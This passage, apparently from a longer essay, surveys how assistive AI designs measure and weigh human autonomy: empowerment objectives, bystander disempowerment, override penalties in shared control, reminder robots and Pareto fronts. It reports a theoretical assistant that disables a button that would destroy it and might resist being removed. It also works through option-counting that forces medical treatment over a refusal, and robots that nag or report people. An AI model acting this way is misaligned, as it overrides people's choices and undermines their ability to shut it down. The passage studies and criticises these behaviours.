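$A$ is the person's action, or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state a fixed number of steps later. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second, which is subtracted from it, measures the variety that comes from chance rather than from the person. The difference, $I$, is called mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways the person might mix their actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do rather than what they are likely to do.

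If the person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain, chance plays no part and the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when the outcomes are equally likely, which gives

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k} \log_2 \frac{1}{k} = \log_2 k.$$

Being able to reliably choose between two outcomes gives 1 bit, and eight outcomes give 3 bits. Two actions with the same result count as one, and a lottery that the person cannot influence adds nothing, however many outcomes it has. Unreliable control counts for less. If the person has two options and each leads to the wrong outcome one time in ten, they have 0.53 bits instead of 1.

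Designers like this measure because the assistant can use it without knowing what the person wants. For example, the assistant can clear a path without knowing where the person is going.

### Assistance via empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were the first to test this idea of assistance with real users. They trained assistants with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

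where the first term covers general aims such as avoiding collisions and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the person's empowerment.

In their first experiment, a simulated person stood in a grid, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. The experiment compared the empowerment assistant with one that tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. When the goal-inference assistant had to choose between two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. With the empowerment assistant, the person also always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. The goal-inference assistant's success rate fell to 50% when any square might be the goal and to 55% when neither of its two candidates was correct. In a typical failure, it put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant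 no new evidence about the goal, so the block stayed there.

In the second experiment, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a game. A software copilot could change their commands but wasn't given the landing site's location. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. With this measure added to the copilot's reward, people landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without it. They also rated their control higher (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

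The copilot helped mainly by keeping the craft steady, but it left players with less control of the side thrusters. When the designers set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high, the copilot tended to override pilots who wanted to land and hover instead, presumably because a hovering craft can still land in many places. People often make choices that close off other options, such as selling a house to move nearer to their children, and an assistant that gives too much weight to keeping options open will get in their way.

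### Leaving the decisions to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to language-model assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code with one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

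They took a set of programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. They then found the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

and trained the assistant to write that much and stop. Here $\hat\pi$ is the model's estimate of the probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 4$, the continuation ends before its total probability drops to 1 in 16.

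The connection with empowerment is fairly loose. Ellis and colleagues use **effective empowerment**, which is the mutual information between the programmer's next action and the later text, given how the programmer actually tends to behave. It leaves out the maximum in the original definition. Effective empowerment can never exceed the entropy of the next action:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \le H(A \mid s)$$

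If the next action is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant do it.

The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming problems. A language model wrote the solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulated tests, where the method raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to reproduce the next stretch of code. Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes each with the new assistant and an untrained one that kept its suggestions to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). They didn't know which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the new one.

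| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from both assistants, so they may have liked the new one partly because it interrupted them less. But in simulation, it also beat assistants that simply kept their suggestions short.

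Programmers could reject any suggestion, so the interface protected their choices whatever the assistant's objective was. Without that protection, effective empowerment would be a poor guide to refusals, because it gives a person's choices less weight when firm convictions make them predictable. The patient who refuses an antibiotic because of his long-standing religious beliefs is an example. If the assistant is certain that he will refuse, the entropy of his next action is zero, and so is his effective empowerment. Taking the decision away from him would not reduce it. The original measure would at least count his option to accept.

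### Whose options count

An assistant can also increase one person's options by reducing someone else's. A robot that clears a corridor for one care home resident might leave a trolley outside another's door. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this bystander disempowerment and define it as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with a discount, $\pi$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy for comparison. If $D_B$ is positive, the bystander has lost influence.

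They generated 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid, each with a simulated person, a bystander and an assistant that served only the person. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximize the person's empowerment and another to infer and serve the person's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
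|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant did this so often because the bystander's movements interfered with the person's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

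These rates depend on the reference policy, an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the person it was assisting. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it counted as disempowerment, even though the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the person's, with equal weight. Across 106 layouts in which the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the person being helped reached significantly fewer goals. A designer who counts a spouse's or care worker's options therefore has to decide how much help the person should give up to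 protect those options.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity is not clearly connected to people's ability to reach goals. They build a replacement in five steps, deriving much of it from conditions they think a measure of power should satisfy. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

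1. **One goal.** A goal $g$ is a set of states that a person might want. The person's capability $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the present state is in that set. Otherwise it is $\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')]$, or 0 if the process has ended. It is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, including their mistakes.

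2. **One person.** The person's power adds up their capabilities over all possible goals:
$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$
A person who can choose among $k$ goals and reach any of them for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with channel capacity. The exponent $\zeta$, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, favours reliability. Four goals that the person can reach half the time add 4 × ¼ = 1 to the sum, the same as one certain goal.

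3. **Everyone.** The power of all the people affected is
$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$
which gives most weight to whoever has least power. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 2 bits each score 1, while a pair with 3 bits and 1 bit scores only 0.68. Simply adding their power, as in the joint objective of Yang and colleagues, would give 4 both times.

4. **The future.** Long-term power combines all later states:
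$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$
The parameter $\eta$ (unrelated to the threshold above) penalizes power that is uneven over time, and $\rho$ penalizes uncertainty.

5. **The policy.** Each action gets a score $Q(a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\,[2^{-L(s')}]$, and the assistant chooses it with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$. A larger $\beta$ makes it choose the best-scoring action more reliably. Heitzig and Potham don't want it to do so every time, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

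The new measure leads to several sensible behaviours. It accounts for people choosing badly from long menus, so the assistant limits the number of options, whereas one that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as possible. The best menu has about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ describes how reliably the person picks what they want. This is about six when $\beta_h$ and $\zeta$ are both 2. In one example, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the assistant asks them to confirm once before it obeys. The assistant also makes binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

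Other consequences are less welcome. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy the assistant, because the person would permanently lose its help. For the same reason, it might resist someone who wanted it out of the house for good. Heitzig and Potham also expect, but do not prove, that the assistant would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought that person most probably wouldn't use them. If they are right, the assistant would be unlikely to get Mohammed his cigarettes.

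### How an option count overrides a refusal

An invented example shows how this kind of reasoning applies to medical treatment. A woman has eight outcomes open to her, so she has 3 bits. She refuses a treatment, which leaves a 30% chance of a severe stroke. After the stroke only one outcome would be possible whatever she did, so she would have $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If the assistant has her treated by force, she keeps seven of the eight outcomes and loses only the one in which she goes untreated. The expected values are

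$$\text{respect the refusal:}\quad 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 0 = 2.1 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{force the treatment:}\quad \log_2 7 \approx 2.81 \text{ bits}$$

An assistant that tries to preserve her options therefore overrides her refusal. The outcome she chose is worth only 3 − 2.81 = 0.19 bits, because it counts the same as each of the other seven.

A much smaller risk would be enough. With eight outcomes, the assistant overrides her whenever the chance of a stroke is above 6.4%. With $n$ outcomes, the threshold is

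$$1 - \frac{\log_2 (n-1)}{\log_2 n}.$$

This is about 0.2% for a person with 100 outcomes and 100% for a person with only two, so the assistant would never override the second person. It is hard to see why a refusal should count for less because the person has many other options.

The formulas of Heitzig and Potham favour overriding her even more strongly, because they penalize uncertainty. Suppose $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are all 1 and the process ends at the next state. Respecting the refusal then scores

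$$-\log_2\!\left(0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + 0.3 \times 1\right) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

against 2.81 for forcing the treatment, and the threshold falls from 6.4% to 2%. Since the policy involves chance, the assistant would sometimes respect her refusal anyway. With $\beta = 1$ it would force the treatment 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time.

The result also depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose four of the eight involve going untreated, perhaps because the designer counts being at home, with her sister, abroad or in a hospice as separate outcomes. Forced treatment now leaves four outcomes, or 2 bits. Respecting the refusal scores higher, at 2.1 bits, although nothing about the woman or her illness has changed. Heitzig and Potham recognize that a list of goals can include many variations of some goals and few of others. One solution they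 suggest is to count every state as a goal, but the designer still has to choose the states.

More information about her goals could help. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could give more weight to the goals a person is likely to have. This would bring the approach closer to an assistance game, in which the assistant learns what the person wants. If it learned that going untreated mattered more to her than the other seven outcomes together, it might leave her alone.

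### Short-term limits and long-term autonomy

A defender of the option count could accept that the assistant should override her, because a severe stroke would damage her ability to run her own life far more than one forced treatment would. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that others can limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and the 123 participants were older people, professional carers, or friends and relatives who provided care.

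The groups discussed fictional cases in which people refused help. Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and is happy for the robot to remind her about antibiotics, but she resists its prompts to move and misleads her nurse about how much she moves. Louis, 75, often falls and usually gets up by himself, so he doesn't let the robot alert his family. After one fall he could not get up for some time and developed a bladder infection.

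The argument from long-term autonomy works quite well for Louis. An alert would take away some of his privacy, but he could still send his visitors away, and it might prevent an illness that would make him much more dependent. Jenkins and Draper also suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to information about them and review the decision from time to time. Louis could then agree to an alert whenever he had been on the floor for, say, 20 minutes, and nobody would have to override him.

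Some participants had a different reason for interfering. Louis's daughters-in-law had to look after him when he was ill, so they thought the family was entitled to a say. This may be a good reason, but it isn't paternalistic, because it concerns the family's good rather than his. Counting Louis's own options doesn't take this reason into account.

Forced treatment is harder to defend in this way. The argument has no obvious stopping point, since almost anything that keeps people healthy also keeps their options open. The thresholds above would allow an assistant to override most refusals of useful medicine, and probably many decisions about food and exercise. To avoid this, a defender might allow only limits that are brief and reversible, or that the person would later accept. These conditions are sensible, but they need a justification other than the option count.

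Having options also differs from having one's choice respected. Suppose two women receive the same treatment and can then reach the same seven outcomes, but one agreed to it and staff held the other down. Both have 2.81 bits of empowerment, because the measure depends on their current state and not on how they got there. The designer could record in the state that staff overrode the second woman and penalise it, but the penalty, not the option count, would then represent respect for her choice. One might also object that a penalty treats her refusal as one consideration among others. Even without that objection, the example shows that empowerment at best measures how far an assistant promotes autonomy, and that an assistant can promote autonomy without respecting it.

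### When fewer options help

More options do not always help people get what they want. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player chose one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring healthy tiles. Players aimed to save as much forest as possible, and the top tenth earned double pay.

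An AI trained on the game scored every burning tile from 0 to 1. The system then let the player choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best, and faded out the rest. A parameter $\varepsilon$ set how close a tile's score had to be, with a little randomness added. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the player could choose any burning tile, and at $\varepsilon = 0$ there was usually only one choice.

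Players did best with $\varepsilon$ at around 0.1. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who played without the system. It was also 2.31% higher than the AI's, although the AI alone did much better than people alone. Letting players choose from a few good options therefore worked better than letting them choose freely or leaving the choice to the AI.

By the option count, the system made these players worse off. If 16 tiles are burning and the system fades out 12, the player's immediate choice falls from 4 bits to 2. The goal-based measure reflects the system's benefit somewhat better, because it accounts for people's mistakes and players became better at saving the forest. But it also adds up every other goal a player might have, such as protecting one favourite corner of the map, and the faded tiles may have made some of those goals harder to achieve. The assistant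 can count the narrowing as a clear improvement only if it knows the player's goal.

Straitouri and colleagues knew their participants' goal, because they set it and paid people to pursue it. They note that they tested only one toy game. The result could carry over to someone who wants to take her tablets correctly but finds the schedule confusing, since she and the assistant would share a goal. It gives much less support for narrowing the choices of someone who has decided against the tablets. If the AI scores her options by their effect on her health, refusing will be one of the first it removes.

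## Weighing autonomy against well-being in the reward

Once the designer has a number for autonomy, the assistant still has to compare it with health. The simplest method is to add the two together:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{well-being}}(s,a) + k\,R_{\text{autonomy}}(s,a)$$

The weight $k$ converts units of autonomy into units of well-being. It has no natural value, and a small change to it can switch the assistant from leaving someone alone to reporting her. The missed tablet case is simple enough to work through by hand.

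### The missed dose in numbers

Suppose the person has acknowledged a reminder but left the tablet in its box. The penalties here are invented and measured in units of health, so they already include the weight. A missed dose has a penalty of $h$. A report has a penalty of $w = 5$ for lost autonomy and always gets the person to take the dose. Another reminder has a penalty of $c = 1$ for annoyance and pressure, and gets the person to take the dose with probability $p = 0.4$.

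The assistant has two decision points. At the first, it can record, remind or report. If it reminds her and she still doesn't take the tablet, it reaches the second, where it only has time to record or report. The episode is short, so there is no discounting.

The easiest way to solve this is to work backwards. At the second decision point the assistant picks the cheaper of recording and reporting, which costs $\min(h,w)$. The expected costs at the first are therefore

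$$\text{record: } h \qquad \text{report: } w \qquad \text{remind: } c + (1-p)\min(h,w)$$

and reminding first is cheapest when

$$c + (1-p)\min(h,w) < \min(h,w), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p\,\min(h,w) > c.$$

This is the earlier rule for reminders, $pG > c$, except that the assistant can now fall back on a report. A successful reminder avoids the penalty of the better fallback, which is the smaller of $h$ and $w$. With these values of $p$ and $c$, a reminder is worth giving if $h$ and $w$ are both above 2.5.

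| Cost of a missed dose | Record now | Report now | Remind first | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 2$ | 2 | 5 | 2.2 | Record |
| $h = 4$ | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | Remind, then record |
| $h = 20$ | 20 | 5 | 4 | Remind, then report |

In the last row, the penalty for reminding first would still be 4 if $h$ were 2,000, because a report always leads to the dose being taken in time. That is a strong assumption for a medicine like insulin. If waiting to see whether the reminder works adds a health penalty of more than 1, the total penalty for reminding first exceeds 5, and the assistant should report at once.

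Lowering $w$ from 5 to 2 has the same effect. Reporting at once then carries a penalty of 2, and reminding first carries a penalty of 2.2. Someone who sees the assistant report immediately can't tell whether its designer thought the medicine was urgent or gave little weight to the person's privacy. The lower $w$ also changes the middle row, $h = 4$, where the assistant used to remind her once and then accept her refusal. Now it reports her without asking again.

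### Why the assistant nags

If the assistant can give any number of reminders and each works with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ on average, at an expected cost of $c/p = 2.5$. This is less than $\min(h,w)$ in the second and third rows, so the assistant keeps reminding her until she gives in. For $h = 2$ it still records straight away.

The weights are unchanged, but the person's position is much worse. At $h = 4$, her refusal used to stand 60% of the time, and now it never does. The assistant also ignores the annoyance it has already caused, because past annoyance doesn't affect which action is best next. At $h = 20$, the first five reminders have a 7.8% chance of all failing. By then they have burdened her as much as a report would have, and the assistant still gives her a sixth.

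The nagging occurs because $p$ and $c$ stay fixed no matter how often she refuses. The model also counts a dose in full even when she takes it only to stop the reminders.

Letting $p$ fall is enough to end the nagging. Suppose reminders work with the probabilities calculated earlier for the soap prompts, 32.5%, 21% and 13%. For $h = 20$, multiplying these by $\min(h,w) = 5$ gives 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, so the assistant reminds her twice and then reports. For $h = 4$, it reminds her once and then records. This behaviour is better, but the reason for it is slightly wrong, because the assistant stops when reminders become ineffective. It will therefore remind a person who is easy to wear down more often than a stubborn one. To represent her refusals, the designer should also make $c$ rise each time she says no.

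### The simulated reminder robot

Ramanayake and Nallur built something close to this rising cost into their simulated robot. At every step, it gives each possible action a score for autonomy:

| What the robot does | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction, such as a snooze | +1 |
| Only records the missed dose | +0.5 |
| Acts when the person has given no instruction | 0 |
| Gives follow-up reminder number $f$ | −0.1 × $f$ |
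| Disobeys an instruction, or reports the missed dose | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains the person | −1 |

Some of these numbers are hard to defend. On this scale, for example, telling a care worker about a missed tablet is 70% as bad as holding someone down. A second score, for well-being, depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses in a row the person has missed.

The robot starts with two rules, to obey the person and to report a dose that she acknowledged but didn't take. It can break a rule only if the elder-care practitioner's advice on similar cases supports doing so and the action fits the robot's "character". A character sets thresholds for autonomy, well-being and risk that an action has to meet. The robot doesn't add the autonomy and well-being scores together.

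Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters in six cases, combining three medicines with either no earlier missed doses or two. All four robots reported at once if the medicine was insulin, or if it was a blood-pressure tablet and the person had already missed two doses. They differed in the other three cases:

| Case | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate on everything | Favours well-being, accepts risk |
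|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
| Blood-pressure tablet, none missed | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Painkiller, two missed | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |

Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The lowest of the 48 ratings was a 2, for the moderate robot that kept asking about the painkiller. The six ratings for robots that kept reminding average 2.8, and the other 42 average 4.3.

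The nagging has a different cause here than in the MDP. In the case that received the 2, recording the missed dose would have lowered well-being too much for the moderate robot's character. Reporting it would have gone against the practitioner's advice and reduced autonomy too much. Each limit is reasonable alone, but together they ruled out both ways to stop nagging.

The rising penalty for reminders also has less effect than it should, because the robot scores each step separately and never adds up the penalties. The first four follow-ups score −1 in total, which is already worse than the score for a report. But a sixth follow-up scores only −0.6 on its own, so the robot still rates it better for autonomy than reporting, even though all six total −2.1.

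The ratings can't show which character is best. The ethicists took each robot's character into account, so they were partly judging whether it acted consistently with that character. When the person had missed two blood-pressure tablets, all four robots did the same thing and got ratings from 3 to 5. One ethicist gave the two robots that favoured autonomy lower ratings because they followed the practitioner's advice.

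*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) includes a robot that adds up its scores for autonomy and well-being with equal weights. In the simulation, a resident tells the robot not to follow them into the bathroom and then fails to come out. The equal-weight robot obeyed for so long that it might have been too late to call for help, while a robot that could break rules on expert advice went in after about 15 minutes. When the resident was merely slow and came out after 20 minutes, the equal-weight robot had been right to wait and the second robot had intruded unnecessarily.

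Whether equal weights are neutral depends on the scales of the scores. Obeying scores 1 and disobeying scores −0.7. If the designers had doubled every well-being score, the effect would have been much the same as doubling the weight on well-being.

### Charging for each override

The same problem arises in shared control, where a person and a program steer one device together. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the program replaces the person's action with a different one:

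$$\bar R = R - \lambda\, I, \qquad I = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the program overrides the person} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program therefore overrides the person only if the expected gain from doing so exceeds $\lambda$. In the medication case, $w$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

Tan and colleagues found that a good $\lambda$ is hard to guess, because it varies with the task and with the scale of the rewards. They let the designer choose an acceptable rate of overrides, $c'$, and adjust $\lambda$ automatically during training:

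$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(I - c')$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size. If the program overrides too often, $\lambda$ rises and overriding becomes less attractive. The method leaves out discounting, which would shrink the penalty for overrides as an episode went on. It worked with simulated players of two video games.

A rate is easier to discuss than a penalty. A resident's family may have no opinion about $\lambda = 5$ but a definite opinion about one report a month. The rate still implies a price for overrides, though, and it can have odd effects. If the program seldom needs to override anyone, $\lambda$ falls towards zero, and the program then overrides people for trivial gains until it reaches the permitted rate. (Tan and colleagues also tried a fixed budget of overrides, which is a constraint and not a weight.)

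McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, object that overriding isn't bad in itself, so a designer should discourage only the unnecessary cases. Their program overrides a person only when its own action is better for every goal the person might have. It uses the score

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big[\,Q(s, a_{\text{program}} \mid g) - Q(s, a_{\text{person}} \mid g)\,\big]$$

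where $G$ is the set of possible goals and $Q$ is the value of an action for someone pursuing goal $g$, estimated from an expert program trained in simulation. $A$ is 1 only if the program's action is better for all the goals, and otherwise the person's action goes ahead. This needs no penalty and no weighting of one goal against another.

Eight people tested the method by landing a simulated spacecraft, without knowing which form of help they were getting:

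| | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% |
| Copilot always adjusts the controls | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Copilot overrides only if better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

They felt that their inputs mattered about as much under the third arrangement as when they flew alone, and significantly more than with the always-on copilot. McMahan and colleagues also used simulated pilots to compare their rule with the penalty method. With a pilot who made random errors, landings succeeded 83% of the time under the rule and 58% under the penalty.

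The rule works well here because nobody playing the game wants to crash, so a crash is a mistake whatever the goal. Like soft paternalism, the rule corrects people's means and leaves their ends alone. When someone refuses medicine, the outcome depends on the list of goals. If the list includes "live without this drug", reporting the refusal is worse for that goal, so the assistant will never override a refusal, even from someone who is confused. If every goal on the list requires good health, every refusal counts as a mistake. A person who tells a lifting robot to drop them from a balcony could also be pursuing a goal that a complete list would have to contain. The designer has to decide which goals count as possible instead of choosing a weight, and that decision has much of the same effect.

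### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to search for the right weight. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure both. If autonomy and health are incommensurable, a statement like "one report is as bad as five units of health" does not describe anything. Chang writes that widespread incommensurability would make standard models of choice inaccurate at best and "fundamentally misguided" at worst. These models include cost-benefit analysis and the models that health services use to ration treatment.

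Incommensurable values can still be comparable. No unit measures both the pleasure of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is clearly worth more. Likewise, an assistant wouldn't need an exchange rate between well-being and autonomy to know that saving a life matters more than avoiding one reminder. Closer cases are harder. Chang thinks two options can be **on a par**, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

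Chang's argument for this relation uses small improvements. Suppose that, for the blood-pressure tablet, reporting is neither better nor worse than recording, and that a small change then improves the report, perhaps sending it to a care worker the person likes a little more. If the two options were equally good before the change, the improved report must now be better than recording. But if the choice still seems just as hard, the options were not equally good to begin with.

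A reward function can't represent this. If $h = w = 5$, recording and reporting tie, and if $w$ then falls to 4.9, reporting is always preferred. Because rewards are numbers, even a slight improvement to one option breaks a tie.

Chang argues that ignorance of the true weights doesn't explain every hard choice, because some choices are hard even when people have authority over the facts. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie can judge that neither tastes better to them, and can judge the same after someone adds cream to the pie. They aren't missing any information about their own enjoyment. This is fairly persuasive for desserts, but the assistant is choosing on behalf of someone else. It may find the choice hard mostly because it doesn't know what that person cares about, even though the person finds it easy.

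### Recognizing a hard choice

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognize hard choices and bring in a human to help. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang now leads a team of engineers and philosophers developing tools to do this. On Chang's view, a hard choice should never be settled by tossing a coin merely because neither option is better.

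Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests that a machine could recognize a hard choice by using several reward functions, each with a different but permissible set of weights. If every function ranks the same option first, the machine chooses it. If the rankings differ on which option is best, the choice is hard. Wang uses "incommensurable" for the options themselves, when neither is better and they aren't equal. The proposal is a concept that Wang has not built.

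It is easy to try on the missed dose. Suppose the permissible values of $w$ are 3, 5 and 8, with $c$ and $p$ as before:

| | $w = 3$ | $w = 5$ | $w = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 2$ | Record | Record | Record |
| $h = 4$ | Remind, then report | Remind, then record | Remind, then record |
| $h = 20$ | Remind, then report | Remind, then report | Remind, then report |

The three versions lead to different actions only at $h = 4$, and only after the reminder has failed. In all three, the assistant should remind her first. Raising $h$ slightly, to 4.2 for example, doesn't remove the difference, which is what Chang's argument requires. So the method finds a hard choice in a sensible place, although someone still has to decide which weights are permissible.

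It is less clear what the assistant should do next. Wang points out that calling in a human often defeats the purpose of a machine, as in driving, where hard choices may come up constantly. In the case of the missed dose, asking a care worker what to do about the refusal also means reporting it, which is one of the two disputed options. An assistant that defers to a human in every hard choice would therefore always report the refusal.

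It would be better to consult the person herself. Wang argues that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and that in doing so they partly decide what sort of person to be. Wang also argues that no known technology lets a machine revise its aims in a comparable way. If this is right, the person has more standing than the assistant, its designer or the care worker to decide how much her health matters relative to her privacy. She could decide this in advance, without the pressure of someone waiting for her to take a tablet.

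### What a policy implies about weights

Defenders of weights reply that the assistant has to do something when the tablet is still in the box, and whatever it does implies a trade-off. For $h = 20$, each policy is best for some range of $w$:

- Reporting at once is best if $w$ is below 2.5.
- Reminding and then reporting is best if $w$ is between 2.5 and 20.
- Reminding and then recording is best if $w$ is above 20.

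A designer who refuses to choose a value for $w$ but programs the second policy is acting as if $w$ were between 2.5 and 20. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) calls the set of all reward functions that produce a desired behaviour the **feasible rewards set**. Specifying the desired behaviour in more cases makes this set smaller. For example, if the designer also wants the assistant to remind and then record at $h = 4$, $w$ must be above 4, which narrows the range to between 4 and 20.

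This reply works against a designer who thinks leaving out the numbers avoids the problem. It also helps expose inconsistency. No single value of $w$ fits an assistant that records a missed dose with $h = 10$ but reports one with $h = 8$, so the designer should find a relevant difference between the cases or change the policy.

The range from 4 to 20 describes what the assistant does. It doesn't show that a correct weight exists, and nobody has to believe that a report is worth a particular amount of health to accept it. Chang allows that values without a precise common unit might still be comparable through fuzzy units or a range of precise ones. The two sides may therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both could accept a range, and the dispute is about whether it contains a true value.

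### Showing the options to a person

Another reply is to postpone the weighing. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) reviews such methods from an ethical perspective and treats the reward as a vector with one component per objective. One policy **dominates** another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The computer discards the dominated policies and shows a person the rest, which form the Pareto front.

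For the missed dose with $h = 4$ and $w = 5$, the expected losses are:

| Policy | Loss of health | Loss of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 4 | 0 |
| Remind, then record | 2.4 | 1 |
| Remind, then report | 0 | 4 |
| Report at once | 0 | 5 |

Reporting at once is dominated, because reminding first protects her health equally well and reduces her autonomy less on average. The other three policies are undominated, and someone can choose among them without stating how much health benefit would offset the autonomy lost through a report.

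However, the autonomy column already contains a weight, because it treats one report as equal to five reminders. If the designer gives reminders and reports separate columns, reporting at once is no longer dominated, because it involves no further reminders, and all four policies survive. More objectives generally mean more surviving policies, and Deschamps and colleagues note that the full set can be too large to compute. They add that users find it difficult to choose from the set, especially with more than three objectives, when the set is hard to draw.

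Vectors do reveal some options that a weighted sum would miss. Suppose another policy, such as asking a neighbour to look in, loses 1 in health and 3 in autonomy. No policy in the table dominates it, but no pair of weights makes it the best choice either, because a mixture of two other policies does better. If the assistant follows "remind, then record" a third of the time and "remind, then report" the other two thirds, the average losses are 0.8 in health and 3 in autonomy.

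Whether the mixture is better depends on whether the average over many runs matters more than the outcome of each run. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two clients, each of which could leave if neglected. If the company picks one client at random to serve for a whole run, it treats both fairly on average but neglects one of them in every run. They also warn that random policies may be ethically questionable in medical treatment. A resident might reasonably prefer a visit from the neighbour to having the assistant decide at random whether to report her.

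Wang objects that the Pareto front doesn't identify hard choices either. If one reminder would save a person's life, giving it and withholding it are both undominated, since each is better on one objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard. The front is useful for removing bad options, but someone still has to judge the rest. Wang describes a simulation of American liver transplants that used it this way. Researchers compared hundreds of allocation rules by total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, discarded the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

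That division of labour suits a public policy better than a care robot. Policymakers have the authority to allocate livers, but if a care home's manager picks the point on the front, the robot weighs the resident's refusals against her well-being at a rate she never agreed to.

### Testing the weights

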